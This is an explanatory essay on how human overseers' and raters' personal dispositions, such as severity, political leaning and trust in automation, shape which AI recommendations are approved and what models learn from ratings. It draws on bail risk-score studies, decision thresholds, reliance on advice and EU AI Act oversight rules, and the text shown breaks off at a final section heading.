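# How overseers' personal dispositions shape which AI recommendations are approved and what AI systems learn

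## Two places where human judgement enters: approving AI outputs and rating them for training

People judge the outputs of AI systems at two points. An overseer approves, changes or rejects a system's recommendation before it takes effect. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) judges outputs so that a company can use those judgements to train or test a model. Overseers and raters differ in strictness, politics, experience with AI systems and trust in them. These differences may affect which recommendations take effect and, through training, how a model treats everyone who uses it.

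Judges in four Utah counties are overseers in this sense. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there logs into an online system and reads the charges, a one- or two-paragraph sworn statement from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge chooses to look up. There is no hearing and nobody argues for either side. The judge then decides whether the arrested person must post cash bail. For a randomly chosen share of defendants, researchers also showed the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses the person's age and eight facts about past offences to rate the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and to flag the risk of a violent offence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges saw the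 PSA, they imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 46.1% of all cases, compared with 52.7% when they did not see it. Seeing the PSA therefore reduced this disagreement only a little.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the disagreement ran the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that when the judge saw the PSA, the judge was more lenient than its recommendation in 17.1% of cases and harsher in 7.4%. Each jurisdiction writes its own formula for the recommendation, and Utah's may simply be milder, so the difference doesn't show that Utah's judges are sterner. In both places, the judge makes the final decision. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the Dane County judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A decision that departs from it is an override.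 The PSA is a modest tool by the standards of 2026, but a doctor or loan officer who reads the advice of a far larger model is in the same position as the judge.

The rater's job is smaller and more repetitive. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, shows an early rating screen used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A worker chats with the model, receives two possible answers and marks which is better. The scale had eight steps, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced each mark to a simple choice between the two before training on it. Claru's advertisement *Conversational AI Rater* (2026) offers about $40 to $45 an hour for varied work. In one day, a rater may have to choose between rival explanations of quantum mechanics, then between two drafts of an advertisement, then between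 two replies to someone who has asked about a delicate private matter. A physicist can check the explanations, but no such check exists for the replies about the private matter, so raters have to go by their own sense of what is kind, frank or intrusive. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers turn to preferences where no right answer exists, and gives the example of choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish.

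### Disposition, passing state, skill and error

A disposition is a lasting tendency that shifts a person's judgements across many cases. Severity is the clearest example, and political ideology and trust in technology are others. The same odd-looking decision can have three different causes, which need different remedies.

Fatigue and mood pass. A judge who is short-tempered at the end of a long list may be patient the next morning, and over a year such swings partly cancel out. A severe judge is severe even on good days, so the effect of severity remains. A rest break may help a tired judge, but it is unlikely to make a severe one lenient.

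Skill is the ability to tell cases apart. Two judges who would rank the same hundred defendants in the same order of risk are equally skilled. If one demands bail from the riskiest twenty and the other from the riskiest sixty, they differ in disposition, specifically in their threshold, which is how strong the case for release must look before they grant it. An unskilled judge ranks defendants in the wrong order, and can be either lenient or harsh.

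An error is a single judgement that is wrong by some standard, such as a misread file or a click on the wrong answer. A judge can be unusually harsh without making errors, though people easily infer one from the other. Imai and colleagues stress that a bail decision has to weigh the harm of new crimes against the financial and ethical costs of bail and detention. Two judges who agree on every probability can still reach different decisions because they weigh those harms differently, and the harsher judge may be applying a value that many citizens share.

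Later arrests give only limited evidence of whether judges were right to override the tool. In the Utah cases where judges saw the PSA, 14.8% of the people who received cash bail against a recommendation to release were arrested or cited within two years, compared with 11.8% of those whom judge and tool agreed to release. The difference doesn't show that the judges' caution was justified, because nobody observed what the first group would have done without bail. By the study's definition, they also could not be rearrested during any time they spent in jail. The decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

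This defence of severity has limits. By law, a Dane County judge must consider certain factors, including the risk of a missed court date, the risk of a new crime and the person's ties to the community. A judge who ignores those factors, or who is severe only towards one ethnic group, cannot defend those decisions as a difference of values.

### How ratings become a model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text, and in doing so it picks up the abuse and nonsense in that text along with everything else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a later stage, which trains the model towards outputs that raters preferred. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

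1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, for example how harmful they are.
2. Where more than one person ranked the same output, the developer combines their judgements, perhaps by majority. Any rule that does this is a form of aggregation.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the combined rankings. It can then score any output, including those that no rater ever saw.
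4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

The third step spreads a rater's disposition further than an overseer's. A severe judge affects only the defendants on that judge's own list. A rater who dislikes blunt answers sees a tiny sample of what the model will write, but the reward model extends the pattern in that sample to everything else, and how faithfully it does so depends on the formula the developer uses to fit it. The overseer's decision also has a name attached to it, and the defendant can often find out who made it, whereas a chatbot's user has no way of knowing who preferred the tone of its answers.

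Some training of this kind does not rely on human raters. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences still use raters in the same way, but in other methods a language model does the ranking, sometimes under written principles that people have chosen. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer, so personal taste plays no part. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, which limits what outsiders can claim about raters' influence on a particular product.

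AI developers still employ people to rate outputs for training. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' published terms, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), which lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. Some raters are journalists. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work as close to editing, because raters judge whether text is clear, accurate and natural. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and that several lost their jobs for handing the work to an AI, a practice that passes on the AI's leanings instead of the rater's own.

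Whether a rater's disposition counts as a fault depends on the rater's role, which Coyne finds that developers don't define clearly. Raters may be applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, a rater's personal leaning is noise. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Coyne reads this as a search for evidence, in which a rater can still be wrong about the facts, or can be a fair sample of what a community thinks.

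In a third arrangement, the raters are a representative group with authority of their own, like a small legislature. The developer wants to collect their dispositions, so filtering them out would defeat the purpose. Many instructions do not specify which of these roles raters have. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not say by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness is partly why raters so often disagree.

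### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Overseers differ not only in how severely they judge a case but also in their attitudes to the machine that advises them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily, even when it is better than the person's own judgement. Either can be a disposition, in someone who trusts or distrusts computers in general, or a passing state, in someone who approves a recommendation with little scrutiny because the queue is long.

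Automation bias has the longer record of accidents. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine its role in incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

Both definitions contain the word "too", so a count of overrides cannot establish either one without evidence about whether the advice was worth following. In Dane County, overriding the PSA was often sensible. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that its recommendations, applied without a judge, would have tended to do worse than the judge's decisions, largely by requiring bail from people who would have committed no offence if released.

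The Utah figures also imply that judges who saw the PSA imposed bail in roughly 72% of the cases where it recommended release, but granted release in only about 16% of the cases where it recommended against it. Judges who simply distrusted the tool would be expected to override it in both directions. This imbalance looks more like severity, or at least like a different threshold for release from the one chosen by whoever wrote the formula.

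### What European law expects of overseers

The most detailed general rule on the subject is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates people's credit or identifies them remotely by their bodily features among these systems. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Article calls automation bias. The Article has no matching clause on algorithm aversion.

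The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions severity, ideology or any other disposition, so an organisation can comply fully and still have two overseers who would reach opposite decisions on the same case.

An organisation using a remote biometric identification system, which matches people by features such as their face, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital behind this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement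 disproportionate. A second check is a good defence against a mistake by the first person, but it is less effective against a leaning that both people share, and the rule does not require the two to differ.

As of December 2026, none of this is binding yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and policing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their makers change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The legislators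 blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They also weakened a related duty, so that employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, but only to take measures that support such understanding.

These rules rest on the assumption that any competent human in the right place will do the job. The first question is how much it matters who approves. If two judges swapped caseloads for a year, how many decisions would change, and would that be more or fewer than change when a court stops using the risk score? The second question is whether the dispositions of raters, whom Article 14 does not cover, affect what the model learns. If a company trained the same model twice, once on the choices of severe raters and once on those of lenient ones, could its users tell the two versions apart?

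## How a disposition changes an approval decision

Suppose an AI system recommends detaining a person police have just arrested, and an overseer must approve or reject it. Approving may lock up someone who would have harmed nobody, while rejecting may free someone who goes on to commit a crime. How sure the overseer needs to be before approving depends on how bad each mistake seems to them.

### The threshold

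Let p be the probability, in the overseer's view, that the person will cause harm if released. Approving is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrongful detention). Rejecting is a mistake only if harm follows, so its expected cost is p × C(missed harm). An overseer who wants the lower expected cost should approve when

p × C(missed harm) > (1 − p) × C(wrongful detention),

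which rearranges to

p > C(wrongful detention) / [C(wrongful detention) + C(missed harm)].

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. An overseer who thinks the mistakes equally bad approves when the probability is above 50%. One who thinks a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a missed harm requires 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives a possible standard for criminal conviction in the same way. A punitive overseer gives wrongful detention little weight relative to a missed harm, and so has a low threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule outside the courts, to whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation. There, one kind of mistake has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of β, so the threshold is 1/(1 + β).

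The formula treats a correct detention as harmless, although jail hurts a person who would have reoffended as much as one who wouldn't. If detention does harm D to anyone detained and the crime would do harm H, detention is worthwhile only when p is greater than D/H. (The formula gives the same answer if we count a missed harm as H − D.) Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure the two harms on one scale by asking people to imagine being both the detainee and the victim. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

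Given those values, a month's detention to prevent an assault is justified only if the assault is practically certain. Stevenson and Mayson report that in studies of one widely used risk tool, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month to expect to prevent one violent offence. They suspect that courts detain so many people because officials implicitly count a detainee's welfare for less than a victim's. An overseer might defend that discount by arguing that an arrested person is probably to blame for the risk. Stevenson and Mayson find this hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit the intuition is strong and sometimes seems fair.

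### Two overseers with the same skill

Now suppose the AI recommends detaining 1,000 people, of whom 300 would reoffend if released. The overseer forms an impression of how dangerous each person is from their file, which we can represent as a number. These numbers follow a bell curve centred on 1 for the 300 and on 0 for the other 700, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap heavily, so no cut-off separates the two groups cleanly. A severe overseer approves detention whenever the number is above 0, and a lenient one only when it is above 1.

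| | Severe overseer (cut-off 0) | Lenient overseer (cut-off 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders detained | 252 | 150 |
| Harmless people detained | 350 | 111 |
| Reoffenders released | 48 | 150 |
| Probability of reoffending at the cut-off | 21% | 41% |
| Wrongful detentions that equal one missed harm | 3.85 | 1.42 |

The two overseers are equally skilled, since they would rank the files in the same order. As *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains, signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures skill ("sensitivity") separately from the cut-off (the "criterion"). Only the criterion differs here, but replacing the severe overseer with the lenient one would change about 341 of the 1,000 decisions, freeing about 239 harmless people and about 102 who would reoffend.

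The last row of the table is calculated backwards from each overseer's cut-off. At a signal of x, the curve for reoffenders is e^(x − ½) times as high as the curve for the others. This multiple is called the likelihood ratio, and *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules amount to requiring it to exceed some level. Multiplying it by the starting odds of 300 to 700 gives the odds that a person with that signal will reoffend. At the severe overseer's cut-off, those odds are 0.43 × 0.61, or 0.26. The expected losses from approving and rejecting should be equal at the cut-off, so the overseer is acting as if one missed harm were as bad as 1/0.26, or about 3.85, wrongful detentions. At the lenient overseer's cut-off, the odds are 0.71, and the same calculation gives 1.42.

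Even the lenient overseer here worries more about missed harms than about wrongful detentions. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held the opposite view, writing that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about conviction, but an overseer who applied his ratio to these files would require a probability of at least 91% and would approve about one of the 1,000 detentions.

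An overseer's cut-off shows how they weigh the two kinds of error only if they know the starting odds. An overseer with the lenient person's values who wrongly believes that 54% of these people would reoffend would also set the cut-off at 0, and so make exactly the same decisions as the severe overseer. Showing this overseer the true figure of 30% would move their cut-off to 1, but it would not change the severe overseer's cut-off, because the severe overseer already knows the figure.

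An observer also cannot infer the weights an overseer gives to the two kinds of mistake from how often each occurs. The severe overseer makes about seven wrongful detentions for every missed reoffender, although the ratio of the weights behind the decisions is 3.85 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about trials: a 90% threshold for conviction does not guarantee nine false acquittals for each false conviction, because the result depends on how strong the evidence is across all the defendants.

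Better evidence makes disposition matter less. If the curve for reoffenders were centred on 2 and both overseers kept the same values, the severe overseer would detain 268 reoffenders and 159 harmless people, and the lenient one would detain 232 and 74. The gap between them would shrink from 341 detentions to 121. Both would make fewer mistakes of each kind, which changing the threshold alone can't achieve.

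### Whether people's cost ratios really differ

An overseer's disposition matters mainly because people weigh the two mistakes differently. In *Error Aversions and Due Process*, Garrett and Mitchell surveyed more than 12,000 Americans about false convictions and false acquittals. A majority rated them equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. In one experiment they report, participants all saw the same evidence, but 58% of those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions.

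It is less certain exactly how common these attitudes are. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* reports an older poll in which majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all said that imprisoning 20,000 innocent people is worse than letting 20,000 guilty people go free. The polls probably conflict partly because many people pick "equally bad" when a survey offers it. The attitudes seem hard to shift. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, Garrett, Mitchell and their colleagues had a defence lawyer in a written burglary case remind readers of Blackstone's ratio, and so far this has not moved those inclined to convict.

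### How much weight the advice gets

The overseer also has the AI's opinion to consider. Suppose it takes the form of a risk estimate. The reliance weight, w, is the share of the final judgement that comes from this advice:

final judgement = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

Psychologists measure w by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who starts at 150, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so w is 0.38. The paper puts the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3, so people mostly keep their own view.

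If a disposition shifts the overseer's own view by d, it shifts the final judgement by (1 − w)d, where w is the weight the overseer gives the AI's estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 40% and the AI also gives 40%, but the overseer's disposition adds 10 points, so they would say 50% alone. With w at 0.25, the final figure is 47.5%, which keeps three quarters of the overseer's 10-point error. With w at 0.65, it is 43.5%.

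The AI's estimate may have its own lean, b, which adds w × b to the result. The AI's lean would have to be three times as large as the overseer's to have the same effect when w is 0.25, but only a little over half as large when w is 0.65.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models the weight a person gives to advice as w = r/(1 + r), where r is how precise the person believes the advice to be compared with their own starting view. A person who thinks the two are equally precise gives the advice a weight of one half. General trust in technology raises r and confidence in one's own judgement lowers it, so a judge who has set bail for twenty years may well give advice less weight than a newcomer would.

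The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, people ignore the advice, adopt it outright or settle somewhere in between. An average of 0.3 could mean that an overseer moves 30% of the way towards the advice in every case, or adopts it in three cases out of ten and ignores it in the rest. The overseer's lean has the same average effect in both patterns, but in the second, seven defendants out of ten face the full lean and the other three face none of it.

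Overseers who rely completely on an AI's risk estimate still apply their own thresholds. Suppose both overseers in the detention example accept the AI's estimate that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending. The severe one, whose threshold is 21%, approves detention, while the lenient one, whose threshold is 41%, rejects it. But if the AI recommends detention or release, whoever wrote the formula has already chosen a threshold. An overseer who simply adopts the recommendation also adopts that person's view of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

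### When agreement earns more weight

So far w has been the same whatever the AI advises, but under selective adherence it is higher when the advice agrees with what the overseer already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes how people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms become more confident when it agrees with them and may discount what it says when it contradicts them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. The experiments on ideology address how strongly political views produce this pattern.

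The overseer who says 50% where the evidence supports 40% gets advice from an AI that is right on average but imprecise. It gives 60% in half of such cases and 20% in the other half. If the overseer gives the AI's estimate a constant weight of 0.5, the result is 55% or 35%. The average is 45%, so the advice halves the overseer's average overestimate, from 10 points to 5.

If the overseer instead gives a weight of 0.8 to the 60% estimate, which is close to the overseer's own view, and 0.2 to the more distant 20% estimate, the final figures become 58% and 44%, which average 51%. The average weight is still 0.5 and the AI is still right on average, but the lean has grown to 11 points, more than the overseer had without any advice.

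In general, when the AI is right on average, the remaining lean is (1 − average w) × d plus the covariance between w and the advice, which measures how much more weight the overseer gives to higher estimates. In this example, the covariance adds 6 points to the 5 that a constant weight would leave. A court that recorded only its judges' average reliance on the tool would miss the extra 6 points, because the average weight doesn't change.

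Recording only how far people move would be just as misleading. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked stocks with help from an AI. Those who began further from its ranking changed their own rankings more (a correlation of 0.43), but they were less inclined to think the advice was right and gained less confidence. Their larger changes can still be consistent with selective adherence, because people who give advice less weight may move further if they start further from it. An overseer who starts 30 points away and gives the advice a weight of 0.2 moves 6 points, while one who starts 5 points away and gives it a weight of 0.8 moves only 4.

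### Level, pattern and occasion

To find out how much disposition matters in a real court or company, researchers have to separate it from everything else that makes decisions vary. The most widely used division comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply it to cancer doctors, who must outline a tumour on a scan before treating it with radiation. Level noise is a consistent difference between people, as when one doctor always draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise is the part that comes from passing conditions such as fatigue. The book counts it within pattern noise, but because a disposition is lasting, it is clearer to keep it separate here:

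system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose overseer A rates a robbery suspect's danger at 60 and a fraud suspect's at 40, while overseer B rates both at 40. A is 10 points harsher on average, which is a difference of level. But the whole gap comes from the robbery case, so there is also a difference of pattern. The variance between the two overseers on the same case averages 50, half from level and half from pattern. Researchers can't tell from one set of ratings whether the pattern is lasting. A may always be hard on robbery suspects, or may have read that file in a bad mood. Researchers can separate the two only by having the same person judge the same case again on another day.

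Differences in overall severity show up as level noise. A political disposition may show up mainly as a stable pattern, where an overseer is harsh on some offences, mild on others and average overall. A disposition that every overseer shares does not show up as noise. If a court appointed only punitive judges, they might agree perfectly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call any error those judges shared "bias", and in their equation the average squared error is bias² + noise². Calculating that error requires a right answer, and people who disagree about how bad a wrongful detention is won't agree on one.

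### Measuring severity

Examiners have long had a similar problem, since a student's mark depends partly on who marks the paper. Many of them use many-facet Rasch measurement, which, as Eckes (2009) explains in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, extends a basic model of test scores by adding further influences, or facets, such as the rater. For a yes-or-no decision it takes a simple form:

log-odds of approval = merit of the case − severity of the judge

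The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is now the probability of approval. Approval here means granting something the person wants, such as release or a loan, so a severe judge approves less often. In the detention example, approving the AI's recommendation was the harsh choice, so the sign would be reversed. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* gives a version for rating scales that also subtracts the difficulty of the task and the height of each step on the scale.

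Suppose a request for release has a merit of 1. A judge with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of granting it, and a judge with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance. For a much stronger request with a merit of 4, the chances are 98% and 95%. The same difference in severity therefore matters far more in close cases.

Once the model has estimated each judge's severity, it can remove that severity from the results. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* describes the corrected scores as free of differences between judges. But *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that such a model assumes all judges put the cases in the same order. The model has a term for level but none for stable pattern, so it would describe overseer A as somewhat severe even though A is severe only about robbery. Researchers can add terms for particular combinations of judge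 and case, but estimating these terms takes many more decisions.

### Why researchers need random assignment

The equation also shows why a judge's release rate is not enough to measure severity. If one judge releases 40% of defendants and another 70%, the first may be more severe or may have weaker cases. When each case goes to only one judge, both explanations fit the data equally well, because raising a judge's severity and the merit of all that judge's cases by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

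Researchers can remove differences in caseload by giving everyone the same cases. Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021) describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. However, the judges were reading short summaries, and their decisions affected no real defendants.

The alternative is to use real cases assigned to judges at random. Each judge's cases should then have the same average merit, apart from luck, so a lasting gap in release rates must come from the judges. Luck can produce large gaps in small samples. If two identical judges each release half of defendants on average but hear only 50 cases each, their release rates will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time.

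Cases are rarely assigned purely at random. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) gives the example of the US Patent Office, which first sends each application to a group of specialists in that technology. Within the group, the choice of examiner is effectively random among those working there at the time. A fair comparison therefore compares each examiner's approval rate with that of colleagues who could have received the same applications. Comparing examiners across the whole office would confuse their severity with differences between technologies. The same problem arises in a court where one judge takes all the weekend arrests.

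Random assignment also helps show how the decisions affect people. Applicants who draw a lenient examiner are, on average, no different from those who draw a strict one, but more of them receive patents. If their firms later do better, the patents are probably the reason, provided the examiner didn't affect the firms in another way, such as by giving advice. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measure the leniency an applicant faced, they leave out the decision on that applicant's own case. Otherwise a strong application would make its examiner look lenient, which would reintroduce the bias the method is meant to remove.

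Some experiments randomise the advice, either alone or together with the judge. The Utah researchers, for example, showed the risk score for only some defendants. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) warns that judges may respond more to an algorithm when they see it often, or may stop responding after too many alerts. A reliance weight measured while judges see the score in half their cases may therefore not hold when they see it in every case.

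Even perfectly random assignment of cases can't show why one judge is more severe than another. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) discusses an argument by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that a standard assumption in these studies amounts to treating all judges as equally skilled. When skill varies, approval rates can be a poor guide to values. Suppose a third overseer in the detention example has the severe overseer's cost ratio of 3.85 but reads files poorly, so that the two curves are only half as far apart. This overseer's best cut-off is −0.75, because their reading of a file does little to change the starting risk of 30%, which is already above the threshold of 21%. The third overseer would detain about 810 of the 1,000 people, compared with 602 for the severe overseer, who has the same values.

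## Severity and leniency: judges who receive risk scores

Release rates alone aren't enough to distinguish a bail judge's severity from skill, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to measure skill without first estimating the judge's values. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges receive a report on each defendant. The report rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They generally decided from the report, before a short hearing that the defendant attended by video from jail. The judges worked in shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge was effectively random.

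As a group, the judges were hardly more severe than the algorithm, but they disagreed with it about whom to detain. The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, and 83% of defendants went free before trial. (The study counts people who couldn't pay their bail as detained.) The judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. In every 100 cases, there were about ten harsh overrides and eight lenient ones, which nearly cancel out in the total.

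### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. Angelova and colleagues ask what would have happened if the algorithm had also released 80%, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, and overrides it only out of severity, would release the same people and so have the same rate of misconduct, which the study defines as missing court or being rearrested. If the judge's actual rate is higher, the judge must have ranked defendants less accurately, because severity can't explain a difference when both release the same number.

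The selective labels problem arises here too, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The researchers took everyone whose score was low enough to fall within the algorithm's 80%. Some judges had released nearly all of this group and others fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the whole group had gone free. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the same estimate applies to every judge.

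They repeated this for a series of cut-offs, covering release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and joined the results into a curve. They then compared each judge's misconduct rate with the curve at that judge's release rate. A judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck, so they corrected for chance before estimating how many judges were above or below the curve.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm's ranking would have prevented about 300 incidents a year without jailing more people. The method extends a line beyond some of the data, which seems fairly safe here because many judges released almost everyone with a low score.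 When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Taken literally, this means the people they detained would have had a lower misconduct rate, on average, than the people they released. This result is also uncertain, because the difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total.

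Released defendants had about the same misconduct rate whether their judge released 75% of defendants or 95%. If the severe judges had simply set a stricter cut-off on a good ranking of risk, they would have jailed the riskiest defendants, and the people they released would have had a lower misconduct rate. Detaining more people must have prevented some misconduct, since people in jail can't miss court, but the extra people detained don't seem to have been the riskiest.

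The study also allows a rough comparison of the judge's influence with the algorithm's. After adjustment for shifts, release rates ranged from just above 70% for the strictest judge to over 95% for the most lenient. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. For a defendant near that score, getting the most lenient judge instead of the strictest may therefore matter more than which recommendation the algorithm makes. But the gap between the most extreme of the 62 judges probably overstates the real spread, because some of it is due to chance. Two judges picked at random would usually differ by much less.

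### What the better judges did differently

Differences in skill between judges tended to persist. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that a judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second. A court could in principle use such records to choose overseers, but it would struggle to predict skill from a judge's background. The better judges were spread evenly from severe to lenient, and did not differ reliably from the others in political affiliation, years of experience, gender, race or how often they overrode the algorithm.

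The one exception was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. The researchers suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. But with only 62 judges and about eight characteristics tested, one result of this size could easily be due to chance. The group of better judges is also broad, because it includes anyone with more than a 10% estimated chance of beating the algorithm.

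The better and weaker judges treated the facts in the algorithm, such as past convictions, in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from those facts alone. If the better judges had followed the model's predictions of their own decisions, they would have done no better than the weaker judges. Their actual decisions were better than those predictions, while the weaker judges' decisions were worse than the ones predicted for them. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from information that the algorithm doesn't use.

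The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is much help in assessing risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, an accusation that does predict misconduct. They might therefore seem severe or lenient, depending on which of these habits an observer saw. They also imposed money bail more often, by about 10 points, although the report contained no information about what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

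A natural experiment separates temporary reactions from lasting dispositions. Occasionally a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while already on release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before recovering. They fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and did not fall among the better ones, though the difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant. The drop was temporary, but a tendency to overreact to such cases may be a lasting disposition. The effect fell mainly on non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points.

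Pursuing some other goal might explain why a judge does badly on this test, but it wouldn't justify the result, because the law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at more and less serious charges, the share was at least 74% in every group. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial gaps than it did, so the weaker judges don't appear to have been trading accuracy for fairness.

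These findings can be consistent with the evidence from Dane County, where the risk score's recommendations would have done worse than the judge, because an algorithm can rank people well and still recommend jailing too many of them. The Dane County comparison tested a tool together with its built-in threshold, which was often too strict. Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold to match each judge, so they tested only the ranking.

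### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

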